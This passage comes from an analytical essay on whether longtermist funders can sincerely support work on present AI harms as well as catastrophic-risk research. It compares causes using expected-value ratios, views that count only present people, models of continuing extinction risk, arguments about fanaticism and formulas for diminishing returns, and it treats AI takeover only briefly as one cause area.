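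Even if a funder follows the ranking all the way, step 4 allows it to support present work for "some other end", which covers more than reputation. In the Current Affairs interview *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, Torres concedes that a number of longtermists do give money to relieve poverty, but worries that in their theory present suffering matters only insofar as relieving it improves the far future. A funder with that outlook might pay for work on present AI harms because it expects this to make a later catastrophe less likely.

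Loi and colleagues describe how that could happen. Violations of human rights erode democracy, weakened states fail to cooperate, and humanity then cannot deal with threats to its existence. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as a misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims conflict with human ones, and they complain that longtermists give it far less attention. They admit the claim needs empirical research. But if they are right, longtermists have a strong reason of their own to fund work on rights, and step 4 permits a good deal of that work.

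The side effects would have to be large. In the invented example, a side effect that doubled the value of the work on present harms would still leave R at 25,000. To match the value of the research, $1 billion of work on present harms would have to lower the risk by almost 0.01 percentage points, about as much as research designed for that purpose. Singer thinks that helping people to escape poverty and get an education is as likely to improve humanity's prospects "as almost anything else we might do". One reader who commented on a copy of Singer's essay found it extremely unlikely that fighting poverty reduces existential risk as much as AI safety research does, and said that Singer needed to explain why he believed it. The essay gives no estimate of either effect.

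### Giving for influence

Reputation is the motive that troubles critics most. Gleiberman's evidence shows that effective altruists thought hard about how to present themselves. According to a guide for organisers that she quotes, it is easier to begin with familiar causes such as poverty and animal welfare, but organisers should also mention AI so that newcomers do not feel they have fallen for a "bait and switch".

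Gleiberman herself calls the movement's interest in AI "hidden in plain sight", and Open Philanthropy had openly made AI safety a priority by 2016. She did not interview members, because she expected them to be less candid with her than with one another online. Her method works well for studying how a movement recruits people, but it cannot show why a particular donor gave money to fight poverty. That donor may have wanted both to help poor people and to make the movement look good.

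Utilitarians have a special difficulty here, because they may have reason to keep quiet about their aim of maximising good if people would do more harm than good by pursuing it. Another commenter on Singer's essay wrote that if a view is true but dangerous, its supporters should probably be "strategic about how one discusses it publicly". Critics can fairly ask whether a funder who thinks this way would profess concern for present harms only because doing so is useful.

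Sebo distinguishes deception from indirect reasoning. A soccer player who wants to win the World Cup follows tactics that serve that aim, without working out how each pass affects the chance of winning it. The player hides nothing by doing so. Similarly, a funder could tell a team to reduce algorithmic discrimination without asking it to justify every grant by its effect on the far future.

Sebo considers systematic deception risky and damaging because someone is likely to leak the truth. This gives a funder who cares about its influence a practical reason to be honest. The reason is stronger for facts than for motives, because outsiders can discover that a promised grant never arrived but may never learn why a real grant was made.

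When a legal charity gets a false fraud accusation overturned, the family benefits whatever the donor's motive, and the 20,000 people in the example survive even if the funder only wanted good publicity. But motive can affect which projects a donor funds and for how long. A donor who wants publicity will prefer projects that attract attention, and may leave when the attention fades. A donor who cares only about the far future might fund work against AI surveillance, because such surveillance could help a dictatorship last, but ignore unfair credit scoring. Someone who cares about the victims for their own sake has a reason to keep helping them even when the attention fades or their problem has no bearing on the far future.

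Grants may also harm people they don't reach. Crary objects to reputation laundering because it protects wealthy donors from questions about the harm their businesses do. If a company pays for a few audits and so avoids a law that would have required many more, the public could end up worse off, even though each audit helps someone.

These motives can coexist. Sebo observes that people who commit themselves to a project or a relationship usually come to value it for its own sake, whatever wider purpose their theory gives it. A grants officer who spends years with people harmed by an algorithm may care deeply about them, even if the foundation hired the officer to improve its image.

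### Sincerity and consistency

A promise is sincere if the person who makes it intends to keep it. Step 5 adds the condition that keeping it must take something away from the top priority, which is too strict. Parents who can afford to educate both their children can sincerely promise to do so, even though neither child has to give anything up. A funder may be in a similar position if further research on catastrophic risk would add little. Sacrifice is evidence of sincerity because it is harder to fake, but a promise can be sincere without it.

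Saying that both kinds of harm matter does not commit anyone to donate. Tallinn, whose working group at the Institute for Advanced Study agreed on such a statement, can believe it and still give all his money to one of the two causes. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* illustrates the point with a campaigner against genocide, whom nobody would call heartless for not working on local homicides. But a funder who promises to pay for work on both while intending to pay for only one is lying.

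Step 6 does not follow even if every earlier step is true. A funder who ranks causes by expected value and also promises money to present harms may be inconsistent rather than insincere, since people often mean promises that their theories do not support. While Beckstead was writing a thesis on the "overwhelming importance" of the far future, he gave thousands of dollars from an income of about $20,000 a year to fight global poverty. This shows that someone can accept longtermism and still make sacrifices for people alive today. It is weaker evidence about foundations, because a person who is generous with a salary may follow the theory more strictly when allocating other people's money.

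Crary accepts that many longtermists, including donors, are "sincerely committed" to what they see as a uniquely important moral cause. But they could sincerely believe in longtermism without meaning what they say about present harms. A donor wholly devoted to the far future has more reason to break a promise about the present than one who only half believes the theory.

To prove insincerity, a critic would have to show that the funder never intended to pay, or planned from the start to stop once the promise had served its purpose. Internal messages or a pattern of announcements without grants might show this. None of these critics offers such evidence about a funder's promise to address both kinds of AI harm. Gleiberman comes closest, but her evidence concerns poverty and how a movement recruits.

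Inconsistency is still a serious fault in a funder. A funder may sincerely support work on present harms for years, against its own theory, and then end the grants when a new director takes the theory more seriously or someone repeats the calculation with a larger estimate of the future population. The director might see this as correcting a mistake. An organisation that depended on the money would be hardly better off than if the promise had been insincere. The funder could lower this risk by fixing a share for present harms in advance or by making multi-year grants, so that a change of director would not immediately end the work.

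## The case for reducing catastrophic risk without counting distant generations

Step 2 of the critics' argument is that work on catastrophic AI risk does enormously more good per dollar than work on present harms. The figure of 50,000 for R depends almost entirely on people who may live in the distant future. Many people who fear AI don't count those future people. They expect the danger to come soon enough to kill people alive today, and they think that is reason enough to act.

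### The example with only present people

The invented funder still has $1 billion, and its research still cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the research saves 800,000 expected lives:

R = (8 billion × 0.0001) ÷ 200,000 = 800,000 ÷ 200,000 = 4

Research still does more good per dollar, at $1,250 per expected life compared with $5,000. But an error in the assumed risk reduction could now easily reverse the ranking.

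| Cut in extinction risk from $1 billion | Expected present lives saved | Cost per life | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | $125 | 40 |
| 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 | $1,250 | 4 |
| 0.001 percentage points | 80,000 | $12,500 | 0.4 |

If future generations aren't counted, research on catastrophic risk does less expected good than work on present harms when it lowers the risk by less than 0.0025 percentage points, a quarter of what the example assumes. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate for the same money was 0.001 percentage points. At that estimate, work on present harms does 2.5 times as much expected good.

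The date of the catastrophe also starts to matter. If it came in fifty years, and half of the people alive today had already died of other causes, R would be 2. Counting years of life instead of lives could also lower R. If the 200,000 people saved now were children with 60 years ahead of them, and the average victim of the catastrophe would have lost 40, R would be about 2.7.

### What governments and donors could pay for present people's sake

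In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make the most detailed argument of this kind. They use the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. Agencies estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, often about one in 10,000, and use this to calculate the value of saving one life. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million.

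Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Relying mainly on estimates by Toby Ord, they calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe from nuclear weapons, a pandemic or AI within ten years. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They think that a set of measures costing less than $400 billion would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valued at $7 million each and discounted at 7% a year for ten years, those lives are worth $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the measures are worth their cost even if nobody else counts.

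A private funder needs a stronger result than a highway agency because it can choose between causes and save lives for far less money. If the measures cost the full $400 billion and cut the risk of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, each life saved in expectation would cost $80,000, and R would be only 0.06 against the example's $5,000 per life. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 percentage points more realistic, which would lower the cost to $16,000 and raise R to 0.3. Some of the measures may be much better value than the whole set. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and if they alone produced the cut of 0.1 percentage points, each life would cost $2,000 and R would be 2.5.

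Nobody knows whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match everything people know about this one. They claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of those worlds. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, though they may be right to call it a low bar.

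Estimates for individual donors vary even more. *The case for reducing existential risks*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes a rough calculation from about 2017. If spending $100 billion cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 100 million of the ten billion people expected by mid-century, at a cost of $1,000 each. The nonprofit thought the next $1 billion, spent on neglected areas such as AI safety, might save present lives for under $100 each. The article also cites a more detailed estimate by Greg Lewis of about $300,000 per life. Malaria nets then saved a life for about $7,500, so R could have been anywhere from 0.025 to 75.

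### Funders who expect powerful AI soon

The case for reducing catastrophic risk for the sake of people alive today is strongest if the danger is close, and some funders say they believe it is. George Rosenfeld, who helps lead Coefficient Giving's work on global catastrophic risks, told his friends and family in *A personal letter on transformative AI* (2026) that his best guess was that the world is "on the cusp of changing radically". His team concentrates on risks that could kill billions of people or be similarly bad, including engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control. He thinks humanity will more likely than not avoid the worst of them, and he admits that most economists and policymakers do not share his expectations.

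In September 2026 his employer, Coefficient Giving, appealed for people to found new AI safety organisations, arguing that the world "is not ready for transformative AI" (*Project Tailwind*). EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, has also started a Transformative AI Fund that focuses primarily on global catastrophic risk (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*).

These statements make it plausible that the funders fear for people alive today, but they don't show how much weight the funders also give to the distant future. Someone who expects a catastrophe in five years may count only the eight billion people alive today, or may count 100 trillion by including future generations.

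### Whether people who never exist lose anything

Person-affecting views give a funder a reason to leave out future generations. The philosopher Jan Narveson was an early defender of such a view in the 1970s. Johann Frick, who has defended similar ideas more recently, draws a comparison with promises. People have good reason to keep the promises they make, but no reason to make extra promises just so they can keep them. Similarly, people should make life good for anyone who will exist, but they don't have to bring more people into existence.

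Public support for this view is unsteady. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

The doubt also makes little difference unless it is almost complete. If a possible future life counted for a hundredth of a present one, R would still be about 500.

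Counting only present people can also weaken the case for caution. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will eventually die, and such an AI might cure diseases and slow ageing. Bostrom's models suggest that people who care only about those already alive should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe.

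About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent those deaths, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to save as many people alive today as would die because of the delay. This matters to a funder who campaigns to slow AI down, but it doesn't affect the example, where the research delays nothing. Rosenfeld, who would like the world to slow down, acknowledges that people would die as a result.

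Bostrom's models in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* count only existing people, but in a discussion of the paper he says he would not argue that this is correct. Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, says in *Full speed ahead* that he finds the paper's conclusion abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Thorstad's argument from continuing risk

Someone who counts future people fully can still reject the enormous R. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that if humanity faces a high risk of extinction in every century, its expected future is short, so there is much less to gain from surviving this one.

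His simplest model gives each century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%. Halving the risk in this century alone is worth half a century, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, and removing it entirely is worth one century. Even cutting the risk by 90% in every century to come would add only 45 centuries if it started at 20%.

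In the worked example, the research cuts the risk by a fixed 0.01 percentage points. With ten billion lives in each century and a continuing risk of 20%, preventing humanity's extinction would save an expected 50 billion lives. The research would therefore be worth five million lives, and R would be 25. If the continuing risk were only 1%, R would be 500. The research is worth less when the continuing risk is higher, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

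Longtermists can answer that the danger is temporary. If extinction risk stayed at 20% per century for two centuries and then dropped to 0.01% per century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasted fifty centuries, the same reduction would be worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety.

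Thorstad examines several reasons to expect that humanity will soon be safe and finds them inconclusive. Ord hopes that humanity will become more prudent and patient, but says little about how this would happen. Leopold Aschenbrenner has modelled a society that spends more on safety as it grows richer. Thorstad objects that the danger in this model comes from consumption, whereas the risk from AI comes from technology itself. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but an AI that had taken over Earth could probably also overpower a few colonists on Mars.

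Thorstad sets aside one further possibility, that AI might itself end the dangerous period by managing every other threat. This is a serious gap in an argument about AI funders, since some of them expect AI to do this. A funder need not be confident that it will for R to rise. Even a one-in-two-million chance of the billion-year future that Greaves and colleagues describe, with its 10¹⁷ lives, would add 25 to R. Thorstad's argument therefore keeps R low only for someone who is almost certain that no long period of safety will follow, or who ignores such small chances.

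### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Ignoring tiny chances of enormous benefits seems sensible. If expected value always decides, a donor should give up any certain good, however large, for a tiny chance of something sufficiently better. Philosophers call the willingness to make such trades fanaticism. A stranger who promised to save 10⁵⁰ lives in return for $1 billion would almost certainly be lying, but the expected value of paying could still exceed that of using the money to save 200,000 people.

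Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) accepts this consequence and argues that the alternatives are worse. Suppose a donor can either save a thousand people for certain or take a gamble that will almost certainly save a million. Taking the gamble looks wise, and so does each later trade for a slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more people. A donor who rejects fanaticism must at some point refuse a trade that looks just as attractive as the one before.

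Wilkinson's other arguments are about how a theory could justify stopping. One way is to let additional value count for less and less, so that the total never exceeds some limit. But then how much it matters to save people today would depend on how much value the world already contains, including how happy people were in ancient Egypt. A donor might have to consult an Egyptologist before choosing a charity, even though the donor can't affect ancient Egypt.

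Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas are less willing to choose a side. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024), they imagine someone who is about to die and has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years. That is a good trade, and so is the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the promised life is unimaginably long, but the chance of getting it is less than one in 10²¹, so the person will almost certainly die at once.

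Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has one of three unwelcome results. The first, which they call reckless, is that one should make the whole series of trades. The second, which they call timid, is that one should at some point turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third is that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. Refusing to follow tiny probabilities therefore has an unwelcome result, but so does Wilkinson's position, and a funder who refuses is not simply making a mistake.

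The refusal still requires a threshold below which a chance counts as negligible, and proposed thresholds differ widely. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring anything less likely than about one in 10,000, while the philosopher Bradley Monton has set his threshold at about one in two quadrillion. The research in the example has a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing extinction. Under Buffon's rule, a programme with a slightly lower chance of success would be worth nothing, even to people alive today. Yet Americans pay to reduce their own risk of death by about that much, and agencies use those payments to estimate the value of a life.

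A threshold also gives odd results when many donors contribute. If a thousand people gave $1 million each to the research, each would have a one-in-ten-million chance of making the difference. Each might dismiss that chance as too small to matter, although together they could save 800,000 lives in expectation.

A threshold of one in a million, applied to the whole $1 billion, would avoid this problem. The chance that the research prevents extinction and that humanity then lasts a billion years is one in 10,000 multiplied by one in 1,000, or one in ten million. The funder would ignore that outcome but still count the much more likely one in which the research saves people alive today. If the funder also left out intermediate generations, R would return to 4.

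### How far the reply answers the critics

If distant generations are not counted, the ranking depends on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how much funding can reduce that risk, both of which are disputed. Under the original R, catastrophe research could still rank first if the estimate of funding's effect were a thousand times too high, but at R = 4 the same error would put it far below work on present harms.

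Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over the next century. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes a leading argument for such figures, that AI systems with many different goals would seek power because power helps to achieve almost anything. He answers that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things. Anyone who argues that AI would disempower humanity therefore has to show that it would want power enough to do so. This objection weakens the case for one route to catastrophe but leaves others open, such as people using AI to design a pandemic.

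Experts also disagree about how soon the danger could arrive. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance, and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50%, that AI will rapidly improve beyond every human expert before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. If the danger arrives early, nearly everyone alive today is at risk, but research has less time to help. R depends on how much of the risk the money removes, so a high risk does not by itself make R large.

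The reply is more effective against the charge of bad faith. If only present people count, a funder who pledges $100 million to present harms gives up 80,000 expected lives, rather than a billion, to save 20,000. That is still a large loss, but a funder might knowingly accept it because the 20,000 are much more certain, or because it feels some responsibility for the harm. If the research is ten times less effective than the funder assumed, the pledge saves more lives than it gives up, and the funder should spend more on present harms.

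Only funders who really do leave the distant future out of their calculations can use this defence. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to press governments for policies based on cost-benefit analysis, partly because voters would not accept the sacrifices that strong longtermism implies. Shulman had advised Open Philanthropy, as the 2024 version of their paper notes. A critic who already suspects longtermists of presenting a milder view in public than they hold may see this as another example. But Shulman and Thornley state their reasons openly and want longtermists to commit to the policy in private too.

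Some grants would give some evidence of whether a funder counts future generations. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges where a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild civilisation. These would save few people alive today, so a funder who spent heavily on them would probably be counting future generations. A funder concerned only with present people would care more about preventing a nuclear war that killed billions but left survivors. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war this century is about fifty times as likely as one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Funding research on controlling AI is weaker evidence, because both kinds of funder have reason to support it.

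The complaint about priorities still applies unless R falls below 1, because at R = 4 the next dollar still goes to catastrophe research. A family wrongly accused of fraud may get no more help from a funder who ranks that research above its case by a factor of four than from one who does so by a factor of 50,000. Whether any money reaches the family at the smaller ratio depends on how quickly the value of further research falls as the funder spends more on it.

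## Neglectedness and diminishing returns as reasons to split a budget

A funder who cares only about expected value may still spend money on its second-best cause. Returns usually diminish because donors tend to take the best opportunities in a field first. If research on catastrophic AI risk becomes less productive as it grows, at some point the next dollar does more good when it goes to work on present harms. Expected value alone would then justify funding that work, and step 4 of the critics' argument would fail.

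### Equal good from the last dollar

A funder that wants to do the most good moves money between causes until the last dollar does equal good in each. Until then, it could do more good by moving a dollar to the cause where it would help more. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, explains this rule in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) and writes that the organisation has historically tried to equalise the returns on its last dollar "within and sometimes across cause areas".

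*Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) describes how a funder with perfect information would allocate its money. The funder would list every grant it could make over the next 50 years, rank them by cost-effectiveness, and fund them from the top until the money ran out. The cost-effectiveness of the last grant would set the "bar" that all the others had to clear. The update's hypothetical figures compare a charity that researches malaria treatments with one that distributes bed nets. Each score is how many times more good a dollar does at that charity than in the hands of someone who earns $50,000 a year.

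| Good done per dollar | First $10 million | Next $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria research | 2,000 | 500 |
| Bed nets | 1,100 | 1,000 |

The research charity soon runs out of specialists to hire, while the bed net charity can move on to a region with slightly less malaria. A funder with $10 million would give it all to research. A funder with $20 million would split it evenly, and one with $30 million would give two-thirds to bed nets, even though research is the better use of the first dollar.

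By the same reasoning, a funder with less money should raise its bar. According to *Our planned allocation to GiveWell’s recommendations*, Open Philanthropy raised the bar for its health and wellbeing grants from about 1,100–1,200 in July 2022 to slightly over 2,000, partly because its assets had shrunk by about a third. It therefore cut its yearly funding for the charities that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends.

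This shows that the funder did move money by the rule, but within one portfolio. Open Philanthropy's *Exploring Cause Prioritization in the Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2024) presents equal marginal returns as a main framework for Global Health and Wellbeing. AI risk belonged to a different portfolio, so a critic can fairly ask whether anyone compared the good done by the last dollar spent on controlling AI with the good done by the last dollar spent on helping people it already harms.

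### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Nobody can list 50 years of grants, so funders look for signs that a cause still has good grants left to make. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) explains that the organization's three criteria, importance, tractability and neglectedness, are rough proxies for cost-effectiveness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines them as quantities that can be multiplied together. Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do, tractability is the fraction of the problem that doubling the resources would solve, and neglectedness is the proportional increase in resources that one more dollar buys.

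Suppose solving a problem would save a million lives, donors now spend $100 million on it, and doubling that spending would solve 1% of it. Doubling costs another $100 million and saves 10,000 people, at $10,000 each. If donors were already spending $1 billion, doubling would save the same number of people at $100,000 each.

Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives about 100 times as much research money, according to Coefficient Giving. If doubling the research budget would prevent the same fraction of deaths from either disease, the next dollar would do about 12.5 times as much good against tuberculosis.

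That conclusion depends on the assumption about doubling. *Against neglectedness* objects that the heuristic does not account for how quickly returns fall. If each dollar of cancer research achieved as much as the one before, the $80 billion that others spend on it each year would be no reason to fund something else. A funder therefore needs some estimate of that rate.

### Karnofsky's ten worldviews

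Karnofsky's (2016) rough guess in *Worldview Diversification* was that once a cause such as AI risk or farm animal welfare receives tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. He made an exception for cash transfers to the global poor, where he saw little sign of diminishing returns.

In a footnote to *Worldview diversification*, Karnofsky applies the guess to a funder with ten worldviews, meaning sets of debatable beliefs that each favour a certain kind of giving. One is five times as good as each of the other nine. If a tenth of the budget does one unit of good in each of those nine, spreading the money evenly yields 5 units from the best worldview and 1 from each of the others, or 14 altogether. Putting everything into the best one gives it ten times the money but only doubles the good it does, from 5 units to 10.

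The funder would do better than an even spread by giving the best worldview ten times as much as each of the others, which comes to just over half the budget and yields about 15.7 units. If the best worldview were more than nine times as good as the others, putting all the money there would also be better than an even spread.

Karnofsky then supposes that the estimates contain mistakes, so that one unknown worldview is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. An even spread is certain to fund the 1,000-unit worldview and yields at least 1,008 units. Putting the whole budget into one worldview has a one-in-ten chance of choosing it and yields about 208 units on average. The advantage of spreading still comes mostly from diminishing returns. Without them, the whole budget would achieve ten times as much as a tenth of it, and concentrating would yield about 1,040 units on average,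 slightly more than spreading.

### The formula for two causes

Karnofsky's guess also gives an exact split between two causes. Suppose that spending x dollars on a cause does this much good:

v × x^a

Here v measures how good the cause is and a says how fast returns diminish. If ten times the money does twice the good, then 10^a = 2, so a = log₁₀(2), or about 0.30. The good that the next dollar does is the slope of this curve:

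a × v × x^(a − 1)

Let the funder spend x on research and y on present harms, and let research do R times as much good for the same spending. The slopes are equal when:

R × x^(a − 1) = y^(a − 1)

Rearranging gives the split:

x ÷ y = R^(1 ÷ (1 − a)) ≈ R^1.43

When spending on a cause grows tenfold, the next dollar there does a fifth as much good as before. A cause that is five times as good as another at equal funding should therefore receive ten times as much money, at which point the next dollar does equal good in either. A cause that is 25 times as good should receive 100 times as much.

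Suppose the invented funder now has $2 billion, so it could spend $1 billion on each cause. If only people alive today count, R is 4, and the funder should spend about 7.3 times as much on research as on present harms, which leaves 12% of the budget, or $242 million, for present harms. This split saves about 1,079,000 people in expectation, compared with 986,000 if all the money goes to research. A pledge to give a tenth of the budget to present harms would require no sacrifice from this funder, because a tenth is slightly less than present harms should get anyway.

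With 100 trillion future people, R is 50,000 and research should get about 5.3 million times as much as present harms, which receive $379. If the funder instead gave present harms a tenth of the budget, it would save about 123,000 people now and give up about 380 million expected future lives.

### How quickly returns diminish

Karnofsky called his guess an intuition. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives a theoretical reason to expect a different, logarithmic curve in research, where each doubling of resources adds about the same amount of good.

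He imagines a field with many problems, some thousands of times harder than others, and assumes that hard problems are on average no more valuable to solve than easy ones. If each tier of difficulty has about as many problems as the one below but costs ten times as much, then researchers need ten times the money to gain the same benefit again. This pattern can fail near the beginning or end of a field, or when one discovery matters far more than the rest. AI safety might be such a field, if nearly everything depends on finding one reliable way to control advanced systems.

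Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar does v ÷ x good, so the funder spends R times as much on the better cause. If R is 4, present harms get 20% of the budget. This share is larger than under Karnofsky's guess because the value of the next dollar of research falls faster.

Returns can also diminish more slowly. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that in 2021 Open Philanthropy modelled GiveWell's opportunities with a curve on which doubling the money lowers the value of the next dollar by about 23%. That value falls by 38% under Karnofsky's guess and by 50% under logarithmic returns, which Open Philanthropy has said it tends to assume by default. The table applies each curve to both causes. The middle values of R come from Thorstad's model of continuing extinction risk, with a risk of 20% or 1% per century.

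| R | GiveWell curve | Karnofsky's guess | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $48 million | $242 million | $400 million |
| 25 | $374,000 | $20 million | $77 million |
| 500 | $127 | $275,000 | $4 million |
| 50,000 | Less than a cent | $379 | $40,000 |

*Money for present harms from a budget of $2 billion.*

The choice of curve matters a great deal when R is 4, but when R is 50,000, no curve in the table leaves enough to pay one investigator for a year.

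Returns may diminish at different rates for the two causes. Paying compensation to families whom an algorithm wrongly accused of fraud resembles a cash transfer, and the thousandth family needs the money as much as the first. If work on present harms had constant returns, research followed Karnofsky's guess, and R were 4 at $1 billion each, the first $1.3 billion of a $2 billion budget would go to research and the rest, about 35%, to present harms. Any money added to the budget would also go to present harms.

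Dickens (2016), in *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?*, argues that returns in even the most promising causes are unlikely to fall fast enough to justify spreading money widely, and advises large foundations to concentrate on a few. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Diminishing returns* cites him for the stronger claim that work on existential risk shows no detectable decline in returns. He was writing in 2016, when that field was much smaller.

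The argument resumed in 2026 in the comments on Chappell's forum post *The train to crazy town*. One commenter wrote that going "all in" on the best option makes sense only for a very limited budget, because cost-effectiveness falls as spending rises. Another replied that almost all decision-makers in effective altruism have too little money to lower it meaningfully. The first then asked why grantmakers who care about impact support so many projects, even within one area. The second answered that donors' habits don't show what they ought to do. He thought diversification was good but needed some other justification. He did accept that a donor with about a billion dollars might well meet diminishing returns in animal welfare.

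The number of grants is weak evidence about diminishing returns. An organisation can run out of people to hire long before its field runs out of good projects, and a funder can then support another organisation in the same field. The first commenter also pointed out that Coefficient Giving's spending in 2025 was about 0.001% of the world's economic output. But how fast returns fall depends on the field, and a funder that small can still provide most of the money in a small field.

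Returns may even increase at first. Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Resource Allocation When Projects Have Ranges of Increasing Returns*, study projects where the first dollars achieve little and later ones achieve more, until returns decline. They think this pattern is common when money buys a chance of success, as in research and development. A funder with a small enough budget should put it all into one project, because half the money might achieve almost nothing in either. If a method of controlling AI needs a large team before it has much chance of working, splitting a small budget would be a mistake even at R = 1.

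### When other donors have already paid

The formula so far assumes that nobody else gives. In reality the funder decides how to add to what others spend, and the last dollar's value depends on the total. Let other donors spend S on research and W on present harms, and let the funder's budget be B. At R = 4, under Karnofsky's guess, present harms should end up with 12% of everyone's money together. The funder makes up the difference:

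Funder's spending on present harms = 12% × (B + S + W) − W

If others spend $900 million on research and $100 million on present harms, the funder's $2 billion brings the total to $3 billion, of which present harms should have $363 million. The funder therefore adds $263 million to present harms. If others divide the same $1 billion equally, present harms already have $500 million, which is more than their share, and the funder adds nothing to them.

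More generally, the weaker cause gets nothing if research still does more good per dollar after the funder has spent its whole budget there. That happens when:

(S + B) ÷ W ≤ R^1.43

A pure maximiser can therefore refuse to fund work on present harms when R is only 4, simply because others fund it. But if other donors spent $16 billion on research and $100 million on present harms, the maximiser should give all of its $2 billion to present harms, even though research is four times as good for equal spending.

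At R = 50,000, even a few hundred dollars spent by others on present harms can be enough to remove those harms from the funder's budget. If others spent $100 million, the funder would have no reason to add to that until total spending on research passed $528 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output.

In this formula, R compares the causes at equal total spending. If the funder instead estimates what its own next $1 billion would achieve, as in the original example, that estimate already reflects the projects other people have paid for. Adding a bonus for neglectedness would then count other people's spending twice and exaggerate the case for the more neglected cause.

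### Neglectedness after AI safety's growth

Neglectedness was once a good argument for funding AI safety. In his letter, Berger recalls that very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about rapid AI progress when his organisation began funding the field more than a decade ago. In 2019 the organisation gave $250,000 to a students' side project that trained engineers for careers in AI safety. Its first full cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, takes around 100 people at a time and says that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field.

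That success makes the field less neglected. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If the whole field had grown at that rate while spending on present harms stayed the same, the next dollar of research would do about 42% as much good as before under Karnofsky's guess, or 29% under logarithmic returns. That would shrink an advantage of 4 to 1.7 or 1.2, while an advantage of 50,000 would still be at least 14,000.

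Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If donors gave away a tenth of this annually, that would come to roughly $40 billion a year. Nobody knows how much would go to AI safety. But if a large share did and present harms got little, a donor who only moderately preferred safety research might find that the next dollar would do more good against present harms.

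More spending does not always mean worse opportunities, because the opportunities can improve. Berger says that in early 2025 better AI made safety experiments more tractable, and that money and talent became the main constraints. On this account, returns at each level of spending rose even as spending grew, so a funder could triple its grants and still find the next one as good as the last.

Berger also thinks that a growing organisation should pay less attention to the marginal dollar. Some of its best grants were far above its funding bar, but only after staff had recruited a founder or helped to build an organisation that could receive the money. A search for existing applicants in a small, neglected field might therefore find nothing worth funding. The same applies to present harms, where a lack of good applications for work on algorithmic discrimination could mean that returns are low,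 or that no funder has spent staff time developing the field.

Crowding in AI safety does not automatically strengthen the case for funding work on present harms, because that work may be crowded too. In Smith's interview, Berger responds to the criticism that Silicon Valley donors neglect American democracy, the system that made their wealth possible. He says that his organisation does spend on it but doesn't spend more, partly because the cause is "not as neglected" as problems elsewhere in the world that get far less support from civil society. A funder could say much the same about present AI harms if courts, regulators and civil rights groups already work on them.

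How neglected a problem looks depends on where the funder draws its boundary. Work on civil rights as a whole has many supporters, but few people may investigate how one welfare agency's algorithm flags fraud. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to beat broad ones in such comparisons. A funder who compares the narrow field of AI control with the broad field of discrimination has partly determined the result by choosing those boundaries.

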